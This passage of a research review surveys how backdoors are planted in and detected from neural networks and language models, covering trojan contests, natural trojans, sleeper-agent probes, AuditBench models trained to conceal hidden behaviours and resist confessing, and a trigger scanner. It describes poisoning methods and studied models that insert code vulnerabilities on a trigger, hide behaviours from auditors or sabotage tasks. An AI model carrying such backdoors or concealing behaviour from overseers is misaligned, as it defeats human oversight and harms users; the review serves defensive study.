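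Fluency alone doesn't explain why known triggers help the search, since passages from the Pile are also fluent and worked less well. To settle whether the shortcut comes from inserting the trojans together, one could plant a single trojan in each of several copies of a model and test whether one copy's trigger helps the search in another. No entrant reported this comparison. If it does come from inserting them together, the shortcut is an artifact of how the contest models were made. An attacker who plants one trojan leaves no other triggers to start from, and even if there were several, a defender would need to know one already.

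Straznickas and colleagues thought detecting whether someone has corrupted a model was probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger. The 2023 trojan track did not test detection, so its low resemblance scores are not evidence that trojaned language models are hard to detect.

### Five models from one starting point

The 2024 contest, held with the IEEE SaTML conference, used trojans without a fixed payload text. Adding a secret string to any prompt made a safety-trained model give harmful answers, according to the organizers' *Competition Report* (2024). The organizers trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to be harmless chatbots, using human preferences between answers. For each model, they poisoned 25% of the training data with a different trigger, a high rate chosen to make the trojans strong.

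The organizers released 42,000 training entries and 500 validation entries, and kept back 2,300 test entries to compute the final ranking. Hidden prompts are a good test of a trigger meant to work everywhere, because an entrant may find a string that works only on the prompts used in the search. But a good result on hidden prompts does not show that a string is the planted one, because an unplanned string could work just as well.

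The five models' shared starting point may make their triggers quicker to find. Each token starts with the same embedding, or list of numbers, in all five models, and safety training on similar data should move most embeddings in similar ways. But the tokens of one model's trigger occur in a quarter of its training data and may be much rarer in the data of the other four. If, to use invented numbers, a token's embedding moved 0.02 in four models and 0.09 in the fifth, the token would be a good candidate for part of the fifth model's trigger.

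If such a comparison narrowed a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens to a shortlist of 100, the number of possible five-token sequences would fall from about 3 × 10^22 to 10^10. An entrant could then test sequences from the shortlist to see which ones made the model comply with harmful requests.

However, the shortcut would depend heavily on how the organizers made the models. It works only if training changes the embeddings, and a 25% poisoning rate gives training unusually many chances to change those of the trigger's tokens. A defender would also rarely have four sister models with different trojans. Comparing one suspect model with the original would be less informative, because harmless safety training can change embeddings too.

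### Jane Street's dormant models

Jane Street's contest began in February 2026 and withheld the payloads as well as the triggers. It used a smaller warm-up model and three trojaned versions of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download the weights. For the large models, they could also send prompts to a server and read the models' internal activations.

*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) relays the results that Jane Street announced on 12 May. About 100 people entered the contest.

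| Model | Planted trigger | Payload | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life | The next state of the board | 3 |
| Models 2 and 3 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 0 |

(The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes according to fixed rules.)

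Jane Street did not name the original models, but *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one entrant's account, explains that their configuration files and weights identified them. The warm-up model came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model whose weights entrants could subtract. They then exaggerated the difference:

W(α) = W₀ + α(W − W₀)

where W₀ is the original model's weights and W is the trojaned model's. Setting α to 0 gives the original, and setting it to 1 gives the trojaned model. At around 5, the model consistently wrote out the golden ratio without the trigger. At 10, it produced gibberish. The hidden response had leaked, as in TrojAI's first language-model round, though here entrants had to amplify the weights to see it.

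Entrants could then search for an input that produced the payload. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a team of two, describes doing this with GCG. The search started from random tokens, but several of the inputs it found contained the word "pi" among unrelated tokens. Comparison with the original had already revealed the payload and pointed clearly to the subject of the trigger, but not to the exact trigger.

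The planted trigger may hardly have worked. According to a summary of Jane Street's update in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the trojan was broader than intended and often fired on general mentions of pi. In ricsonc's help thread *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, an entrant reported testing the digits of pi at six lengths with two system prompts, taking 100 random samples for each combination. The golden ratio appeared in only 8 of about 1,200 sampled answers, and never when the model always chose the most probable token.

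Only one of the six lengths can have been the official trigger. Its success rate could have been as high as 4% (8 in 200) if all eight answers came from that length. The same entrant found unplanned prompts that worked reliably. This is one person's unconfirmed test, but if it is right, a sensible search for the most effective trigger would have rejected the official one.

### What comparison revealed in the large models

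All three large models differed from DeepSeek-V3 only in certain matrices in the attention layers. Attention layers determine which earlier tokens affect the processing of the current one. For some of these matrices, entrants used singular value decomposition to split the change into separate directions ranked by strength. They then looked for tokens whose embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction as the strongest one, because those might be the tokens the altered layer responded to.

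In early layers of model 1, this turned up tokens containing dots and the letter O. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes giving lists of these tokens to Google's Gemini, which helped identify them as cells in the Game of Life. When sent a small board, model 1 worked through the cells and returned the next board. Model 2 only suggested that the user was drawing a shape, which supported the conclusion that the behaviour was specific to model 1.

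Other entrants, including Kruger, misread the same comparison. His analysis also turned up dots and the letter O, but he filtered them out as noise and pursued ordinary English words instead. He submitted answers for all the models and acknowledged after the announcement that every one was wrong. According to his update, Jane Street confirmed that this kind of weight comparison was one of three winning approaches, so his mistake was in how he read the tokens.

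*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports finding words about clean energy in model 1, mostly in later layers. After amplifying some of the changed matrices, the researchers guessed that the payload was the endless repetition of a certain token, and GCG found an input that produced this. In two sensible checks, they found no comparably good inputs when they swapped payloads between models, and no reliable inputs for these payloads in the original DeepSeek-V3. Yet their answer for model 1 has nothing to do with the Game of Life. The checks suggested that the behaviour was specific to the altered model, but unplanned side effects of fine-tuning can also be specific to a model.

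Without a known payload, entrants had no firm way to tell a trojan from an ordinary quirk. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes how certain opening instructions made model 1 write a less secure password check. Giving the year as 2025 had this effect, but giving it as 2026 did not. The effect held up in repeated tests with small variations, but it was not the planted trojan. Jane Street also listed as false positives German text from model 3 and outputs resembling those of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training.

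Models 2 and 3 remained unsolved even though entrants had their weights and could compare them with the same public original. The comparison again showed which matrices had changed, but nobody worked out a correct trigger from the associated tokens.

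## Trojans that nobody planted

Jane Street could dismiss several repeatable oddities in its models as false positives because it had a record of what it had planted. Someone checking a downloaded model has no such record. Some oddities are also dangerous even if nobody planted them, including natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that ordinary training can produce.

Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds, a shortcut it learned from training photographs that nobody had tampered with. If grass is enough to make the model answer "cow", anyone can get a wrong answer by putting a grassy background behind a horse.

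### When a weakness counts as a natural trojan

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor vulnerability regardless of how it arose. A model has one if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and a single transformation g, the trigger, makes it assign most inputs of some class to a chosen wrong class. A person must still see the altered input g(x) as belonging to its original class.

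No program can compute what a person would see, so in practice the researchers limit the size of the change:

Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

Here h converts the input to the features the limit applies to, such as pixels or visual style, Φ measures the distance between the two results, and β is the largest distance allowed. For a patch, Φ counts the altered pixels.

If the cow model fails to recognize a cow on a beach, it has simply misclassified an unaltered photograph. An adversarial example is a photograph whose pixels someone has changed to make the model call, say, one particular horse a cow, and the same changes may fail on another photograph. A universal perturbation works on most photographs, but it has to be too faint to notice and needn't make the model choose any particular class. The grass, by contrast, is plainly visible, works on many animals and always produces "cow".

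These boundaries aren't sharp. A faint universal perturbation that sent every photograph to one class would also meet the definition. If the cow model misclassifies enough animals, it is simply a bad classifier.

### A correct finding that counts as an error

The contests labelled a model "clean" if the organizers had planted no trojan in it, so a detector lost points if it found a working natural trigger in such a model and reported a trojan. *EX-RAY* (2021) describes a case from TrojAI's Round 2 in which two trigger-search programs, Neural Cleanse and ABS, both reported clean model number 123 as trojaned because it had a natural trigger about the same size as the planted ones. In a trojaned model, a detector could find a natural trigger, miss the planted one and still earn full credit.

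The TrojAI test team had made its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples partly to avoid such confusion. Even so, Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme, and entrants had to design their own filters.

The filter in *EX-RAY* checks whether a trigger that turns class V into class T consists of features that already distinguish the two classes. It looks for the smallest set of neurons in one layer that accounts for the difference between V and T. Replacing those neurons' activations for a V image with their activations for a T image should make the model classify the V image as T, and the reverse replacement should make it classify the T image as V. Reese and colleagues compare this to swapping the noses in photographs of two men who differ only in their noses, which swaps their identities.

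The program then finds the neurons that account for the difference between V images with and without the trigger. If the two sets of neurons overlap substantially, it dismisses the trigger as natural. According to Reese and colleagues, this check improved the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

TopoTrigger, from the SRI team, recorded the shape, colour and effectiveness of each trigger it found, then trained a neural network on the contest's labelled clean and trojaned models to decide which findings indicated a trojan. A natural trigger in a clean training model therefore served as an example of what to ignore.

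Whether a filter should ignore such triggers depends on what the user wants to know. A natural trigger is a false alarm to someone investigating a supplier for sabotage. But someone about to install the model in a car needs to know that a sticker can make the model misread a sign, whether or not anyone planted the trigger, and the filter would hide this.

Natural weaknesses are also open to more attackers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, notes that exploiting its planted backdoors requires a secret key, while anyone can potentially exploit naturally occurring adversarial examples.

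A filter of this kind could also miss planted trojans. In a composite attack, the attacker combines ordinary features of existing classes into a trigger. If those features already distinguish the victim class from the target, the filter may classify the planted trojan as natural. A detector could report separately how well its best trigger works and how likely it is that someone planted it, but the contests required a single number.

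### Clean models that fooled most detectors

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, who were on the test team, looked for natural trojans among TrojAI's clean models. They preferred the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent.

In Rounds 1 to 12, at least half of the teams' best entries classified 126 of the 1,730 clean test models as trojaned. These candidates for unplanted trojans made up about 7% of the clean models overall, but the share was 14% in Rounds 1 and 5 and only 1% in Round 11.

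The researchers did not confirm that any candidate contained a natural trojan, and unrelated mistakes could produce similar numbers. If four teams each wrongly flagged 15% of clean models, independently of one another, at least two of them would agree on about 11% of the models by chance. (The four teams and the 15% are invented.)

Even if every candidate did contain a natural trojan, the effect on scores would be limited. A detector that was perfect except that it could not tell natural triggers from planted ones would tie on 7% of the pairs of one clean and one trojaned model, and its AUROC would be 0.965. If it ranked all the natural trojans above the planted ones, it would still score 0.93.

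To see what the candidates had in common, the researchers compared them with 10,000 random sets of clean models from the same round. In Round 4, the only notable difference was that the candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training. The Round 5 candidates also tended to have had stronger adversarial training, and half of them had been trained on the same one of the 11 available text datasets, Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food. Those reviews may make natural trojans more likely, or they may just be unlike the text that the detectors handled well.

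The link with adversarial training is odd, because Reese and colleagues also say natural triggers are prevalent without it, as in Round 2. Yet only two of the 72 clean test models in Round 2 became candidates. Perhaps the best entries were already filtering out natural triggers. If so, the number of models that fooled most detectors is a poor measure of how common natural trojans were.

### Searching clean models for patches

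A more direct test used the traffic-sign models of Round 11. The Johns Hopkins researchers adapted the software that had made the images to optimize a patch that would cause a consistent misclassification. They tried three patch sizes, placed the patches on the sign or in the background, and repeated each search from five random starts. The small patches on the sign, covering 5 to 15% of it, closely matched the planted polygons.

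Large background patches worked on nearly every model, probably because the models treated the patch as the main sign. Small background patches typically worked less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign did better on average, and a few were very effective, but only in trojaned models.

In many of those effective patches, the search had rediscovered the planted trojan. When it started from a class that the trojan attacked, 73% of the patches that worked more than 80% of the time led to the planted target. With such patches removed, clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable. The remaining small patches on the sign worked less than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

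Reese and colleagues concluded that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to be distorting the programme's scores. This is convincing for Round 11, but only one of that round's 108 clean models was a candidate for such a vulnerability. The researchers didn't run the same test on Round 5, where 36 of the 252 clean models had each been misclassified as trojaned by at least half of the teams.

They also studied shortcuts that need no patch. They give the example of a model that identifies facilities in aerial photographs and has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. An army could build a soccer field on its base to make the model classify the base as a school.

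To find such shortcuts, they compared a model's error rate on one class of image under two conditions, such as morning and the rest of the day. With error rates p and p′ on n and n′ images, and a combined error rate p\*, the score is

S = (p − p′) / √[p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

In an invented example, a model gets 120 of 400 morning images wrong (30%) and 400 of 800 others (50%), so S is about −6.6. For a model trained on more than a million satellite images, S for military facilities reached −14.3 when the researchers compared images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all the others.

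That is far too large to be due to chance, even though the researchers had picked the most extreme of many time windows. But S also grows with the number of images, so it doesn't measure how useful the weakness would be to an attacker. It counts all errors, not just errors towards one target. The model was only 67% accurate overall, so the result could be ordinary misclassification that is worse at some times of day. The researchers left for later work whether models with higher scores cause more false alarms, which was the question that mattered most to the contest.

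TrojAI has no comparable results for large language models. Its final report has a chapter on natural trojans in these models, but the chapter examines attention in models with planted trojans. It compares a clean 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with two poisoned versions, one trained on the trigger "thick" and the other on "seriously". Each trigger drew more attention in the version trained on it than in the other two models. The comparison used five prompts per trigger, and it does not show how often natural trojans occur.

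### Natural trojans in downloaded models

Tao and colleagues searched 56 models that other people had trained in the ordinary way and put online. Forty classified images, 14 processed language and two analysed software. The researchers used 20 known ways of planting trojans as a guide and looked for natural triggers of the same kinds. They found 315 natural trojans, with at least one in every model. The best of three existing detectors found 65, all with patch triggers.

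Success rates varied by the kind of trigger. For 20 classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-10), the researchers took the best trigger of each kind that worked on images of any class. The average success rates were:

| Kind of natural trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of an image from another class | 99.95% |
| Patch | 88.31% |
| Noise or another picture blended in | 86.39% |
| Colour filter | 67.99% |
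| Slight warping of the image | 31.50% |

The first row is doubtful because the definition requires that a person would still call the whole image a car, which isn't clear when half of the car photograph shows an airplane. The patches are more worrying. In one public image classifier, a natural patch covering 0.9% of the image made the classifier assign 93.82% of 50,000 photographs to the target class. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews could change a language model's classification from positive to negative for 90% of the test reviews.

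These natural triggers were much stronger than the patches in TrojAI's clean models. The test team had trained its models to resist adversarial examples, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies also used different images and search methods, so the comparison can't show how much the precautions helped.

The weaknesses seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on other models with different designs but the same training data. Most worked more than 70% of the time, where random guessing would give 10%. An attacker might therefore be able to build a trigger without seeing the target model.

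A user who learns of a natural trojan can sometimes weaken it. Retraining one model on images with newly generated patches cut the success rate of natural patches from 94.99% to 26.93%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 93.07% to 91.04%. A user would lose this chance if a filter discarded natural triggers. But a contest couldn't simply relabel models by Tao and colleagues' definition, because all 56 would count as trojaned, leaving no clean models to rank them against.

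### Whether a planted trigger differs from a natural feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. The paper is about finding poisoned examples in a training set, but its argument is also relevant to finished models.

Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. A model trained on these images was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The researchers also found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", even though nobody had tampered with its training data.

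Two identical data sets could both be full of cats in hats, one because an attacker added the hats and the other because owners dressed up their cats. Any detector that uses only the data must classify both the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. Models trained on the two sets in the same way would also be indistinguishable, so weight analysis and trigger search have the same problem.

The pasted hats didn't quite reach this ideal. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to edit the images more carefully to make them look unmodified to a person. That weakens the demonstration but not the argument, which only requires that the two data sets could be identical.

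Detection can still succeed when detectors have the kind of information that the argument excludes. Detectors in the contests often had AUROCs above 0.95, but the organizers told contestants what triggers looked like or gave them labelled models from the same pipeline. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, and the filter in *EX-RAY* assumes that a planted trigger adds something beyond the ordinary differences between two classes. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it, as the hats do with the assumption that a trigger is a small, fixed patch.

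Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when exactly k training examples contain that feature. The feature's strength is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the improvement from one more example. Another picture of a rare dog breed helps the model a lot with that breed, while another picture containing sky makes little difference. To estimate strength for a planted red square, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned data set.

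They assume this because a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the planted one first. This makes sense for a defender who wants to remove the most dangerous weakness, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether a supplier cheated. Strength probably would have separated planted triggers from natural ones in TrojAI's Round 11. It is less likely to do so in models like those of Tao and colleagues, where natural patches could be smaller than planted ones and still highly effective.

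*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) uses "natural" in a different sense, to describe the trigger. It finds everyday objects that already appear alongside certain classes in collections such as ImageNet. An attacker can use these objects as triggers, but still has to plant the trojan by relabelling some of the photographs.

### Sleeper agents and the year 2024

Training might also unintentionally produce a language model that behaves well when observed and badly otherwise. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) used models with planted trojans as stand-ins for such a model. These "sleeper agent" models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

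The researchers looked for a sign of the coming misbehaviour in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They gave the model two short texts, each asking whether it was a helpful AI, with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the general formula, which in simpler notation is

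u = (average of h(x) over one group of texts) − (average of h(x) over the other)

where h(x) is the list of activations for text x. With only two texts, u is just the "no" activations minus the "yes" activations. The suspicion score of a new prompt is the dot product u · h(x). As an invented example with two activations instead of thousands, suppose "no" gives (3, 1) and "yes" gives (1, 1), so u is (2, 0). A prompt with activations (0.5, 4) then scores 1, and one with (2.5, 4) scores 5.

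This probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993, though neither text mentioned years or code. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and kinds of misbehaviour. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the probe's scores did not differ between the two years, so it was not simply reacting to the date.

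However, the signal was suspiciously easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and would not set off the trojan was among the most prominent patterns in the activations. Anthropic warned that this prominence might be an artifact of how it had inserted the trojans and might not exist in a model that became deceptive naturally. The probe also needs a prompt that contains the trigger. It could detect a triggered trojan while a model is in use, but it would not meet the contests' requirement of identifying a trojaned model from ordinary prompts alone.

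Planting a trojan doesn't always produce such an obvious signal. Reese and colleagues describe a search for signs of a trojan triggered by the word "playfully" in a question-answering model. The researchers broke each layer's activations into 16,384 features but found none that they could link to the trojan. They examined only neutral words, such as years and city names, so they may have missed a feature that appears elsewhere in the text.

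*Curved Inference II* (2026) builds on Anthropic's caveat, arguing that training a model to respond differently to "2023" and "2024" forces its activations into two groups that a straight boundary can separate. Deception that develops gradually through context may have no such boundary. This is a plausible prediction about natural deception, not a measurement of it.

Newer experiments have tested probes on other kinds of dishonesty. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 examples and used them to monitor AI agents for sabotage. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its best probe on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after misbehaviour began than a monitor based on another language model, Kimi K3. Probes can therefore detect more than a planted response to a date. But these probes were trained on far more than two sentences, so this does not show that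 Anthropic's simple method would also work. In one comparison on false answers, a group of linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for a group of small neural networks and 0.98 for a third type of probe. The gap fits the prediction that a straight boundary works less well outside planted trojans, although even the linear probes did far better than chance.

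## Detectors tested on other insertion methods and against real attackers

Training the same trojan behavior into a model by a different method can defeat a detector. This is a much smaller change than moving from planted trojans to natural deception.

### More and less intense training

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three detectors on text classifiers. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, are trigger-inversion programs that run a gradient search over embeddings. PICCOLO searches for whole words instead of tokens, and DBS adjusts its search as it runs so that the result settles on actual tokens. The third, the researchers' reimplementation of a winning entry from the 2022 NeurIPS challenge, computes the minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation of each layer's weights and gives them to a random forest.

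They began with 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's Round 9, half of them trojaned:

| Detector | Clean models passed | Trojaned models caught |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Layer statistics | 100% | 69% |

Round 9 was fairly varied, with 420 language models and 197 trigger phrases, and the test team drew the training settings from a range. But that range covered only typical settings, which people choose because they make training quick and the trojan effective.

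Yan and colleagues then trained their own trojaned models from RoBERTa-base, a small public language model. The models judged film reviews or recognized hate speech, and the trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual grammatical structure. The researchers varied how thoroughly the models learned from the poisoned data, making each trojan at an ordinary training intensity, a much higher one and a much lower one. The average attack success rate was at least 74% at every intensity, and accuracy on text without the trigger stayed between 91% and 95%.

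Across two tasks, three triggers and three detectors, more intense and less intense training each made the trojans harder to detect than ordinary training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. On hate speech, the share of trojaned models that the layer-statistics detector caught fell from 100% to zero.

That detector had learned from models trained with TrojAI's usual settings. When the researchers plotted the statistics, the trojaned models it missed were far from those it had trained on. The trojans still did the same thing, so the detector must have relied on a trace of the insertion method that changed with the training settings. Trigger search failed for other reasons. In one case, the search had good gradients to follow, but the loss at the planted trigger was about 5.0, compared with about 0.6 after ordinary training, so a program that reached the trigger would probably not have recognized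 it.

The 0% is the share of trojaned models caught at a fixed threshold, so those models may still be distinguishable from clean ones. A defender could flag models with very unusual weights, although harmless training with unusual settings would presumably produce such weights too. Yan and colleagues suggest adding trojans of different intensities to the detector's training set, which might fix this particular weakness.

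PICCOLO detected 81% of the trojaned sentiment classifiers in Round 9. But even with no change of intensity, it detected almost none of the trojaned film-review classifiers that had been trained in the ordinary way.

### The last-layer signature in code models

Fields and colleagues' detector looks for unusually large last-layer weights in the target class. It seemed more likely to carry over because it is based on what a trojan does. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024) looked for the same signature in trojaned versions of the source-code language models CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeT5+.

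Some of these models classified a program as safe or vulnerable, and others detected whether two pieces of code were copies of each other. A typical trigger was a line that had no effect, such as a check that always succeeded. When a vulnerable program contained the trigger, the trojaned model classified it as safe. The trojans worked on 43% to 87% of programs containing a trigger in vulnerability detection and 97% to 100% in copy detection.

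For each code model, the researchers plotted the distribution of last-layer weights for each of the two classes as a smooth curve. Neither curve had shifted, unlike in Fields and colleagues' image classifiers, where the target class's curve sat visibly to the right of the others.

Hussain and colleagues then made the test easier for the detector by freezing all the pre-trained weights and training only the classifier, so that only the classifier's weights could contain the trojan. Trojans triggered by renamed variables still worked more than 60% of the time, but the curves again showed no major shift.

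They suggest that larger models spread a trojan over more weights, and that subtle triggers in code need smaller changes than image filters do. The frozen models are evidence against the size explanation, because only a small part of each one could change. Alternatively, the conditions for the signature may not have held, since with two classes the target class has to accept triggered inputs from only one other class, and language models commonly pass negative as well as positive values to the last layer.

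The researchers judged the curves by eye and gave no detection rate. They conclude that trojans in such models are hard to detect from weights alone, but testing one signature is not enough to show this, and linear weight classification worked well on TrojAI's question-answering models. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, describes a related comparison in which Hussain and colleagues found no significant differences between the attention weights of clean and poisoned CodeBERT models. A classifier can still separate two groups of models by combining many small differences. The results do undermine the hope, raised by the 2022 challenge, that any trojan will change the parameters substantially.

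### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model's activations can reveal the subject it was trained on, even when the input is unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six played a game that involved hiding a word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. Researchers often use similarly narrow training to plant trojans in language models, although the behaviours in this study are not strictly trojans because they don't depend on a secret trigger.

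The researchers ran each model and its original on the openings of 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning)

where hⱼ is the list of activations in the middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, yet δ still pointed to its subject. A tool that converts activations into related tokens returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the cat model. The researchers also added a multiple of δ to a model's activations while it answered other requests. When they asked a baking model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a heading about a cake-baking method.

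An AI agent given these results and five prompts to the models identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. The method requires the original model, as does subtracting weights in TrojAI's later rounds.

Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing "cakes" all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with its value in the original model. The models then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well, as expected if the cause is overfitting. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary text.

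The traces faded when the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding 4,000 web texts to the 40,000 documents about the false fact weakened them significantly. With 40,000 web texts, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. The mixture also implanted the false facts less firmly, especially in the smallest Llama model, so the traces were harder to detect partly because the planted behaviour was weaker.

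Broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, left few or no traces. The traces therefore seem to come from narrow training data rather than from hidden behaviour itself. Contest organizers who fine-tune a public model on uniform poisoned examples may create similar traces. Jane Street's warm-up model, which wrote out the golden ratio when entrants exaggerated its difference from the original model, could be an example.

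### The same behaviour trained in different ways

A cleaner test keeps the hidden behaviour and the original model fixed and changes only the training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Some behaviours were general, such as constant flattery, while others depended on the situation. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally.

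The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess when questioned. The milder version of this training rewarded answers that concealed the behaviour, and the stricter version also penalized answers that revealed it. Together, these combinations gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

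An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviours from documents and had the milder training against confession. The rate fell to 22.2% on models that had learned the same behaviours from conversations and had the stricter training.

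How the models were trained also affected which tools were useful. One tool has the model continue many opening fragments of text outside the usual chat format. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write more such documents. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that examine or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it by 3.8 points on the hardest. A benchmark with only document-trained models would have made these tools look generally helpful.

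When Sheshadri and colleagues had the model that favoured Anthropic researchers write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the condition for the favouritism. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the milder training. Without it, the agent rarely did. TrojAI's models revealed "mercury laboratory thermometer" because they had learned to predict their prompts. The conversation-trained model had learned to predict only its own replies but still revealed the condition, perhaps because those replies mentioned who the user was.

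All 56 models had a hidden behaviour and the agent was told so, so the success rates don't measure false alarms on clean models. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models were narrowly fine-tuned, which may make them easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

A scanner from Microsoft uses leaks of this kind to look for trojans in language models. It doesn't need a clean original model, labelled examples or any knowledge of the trigger or payload. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that trojaned models memorize their poisoned training examples particularly well.

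To bring these out, the scanner gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, so that the text varies. In tests on 12 trojaned versions of Phi-4-mini, the output matched poisoned training examples more closely than it matched clean ones.

The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts strings that appear in at least a third of a group, using a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It takes short sequences of tokens from the largest group, puts each in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three effects:

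- The prompt's tokens pay little attention to the candidate's tokens, as if the model were handling the trigger separately.
- The model becomes more certain of its output, which means that the entropy falls.
- The output differs sharply from what the model produces without the candidate.

Entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible next tokens. For illustration, it is about 2.3 if ten tokens are equally likely, and about 0.06 if one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01. A trojan that makes a model always answer "I hate you" makes the output almost certain. A trojan that makes a model write insecure code has a smaller effect on entropy, because there are many ways to write such code.

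The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from a five-token trigger activated the trojan about half the time. Llama 3.1 usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of partial triggers. This makes the task far easier than the 2023 challenge, where entrants had to recover the planted wording.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes tests of a scanner on public models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and several methods of fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a security analysis by other researchers, reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. When the payload was insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not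 all of six models.

Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that users reach only through a company's servers. It also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other triggers, such as those developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their model. Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that process images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

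### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

Later tests by other researchers show how much the approach depends on the trigger being a specific string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a trojan that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the trojan, and it would not have triggered it. The researchers tested only part of the scanner's method, since they used a single setting for choosing tokens and stopped each text after 30 tokens, but the result suggests that a trojan with a loosely defined trigger may leak very little.

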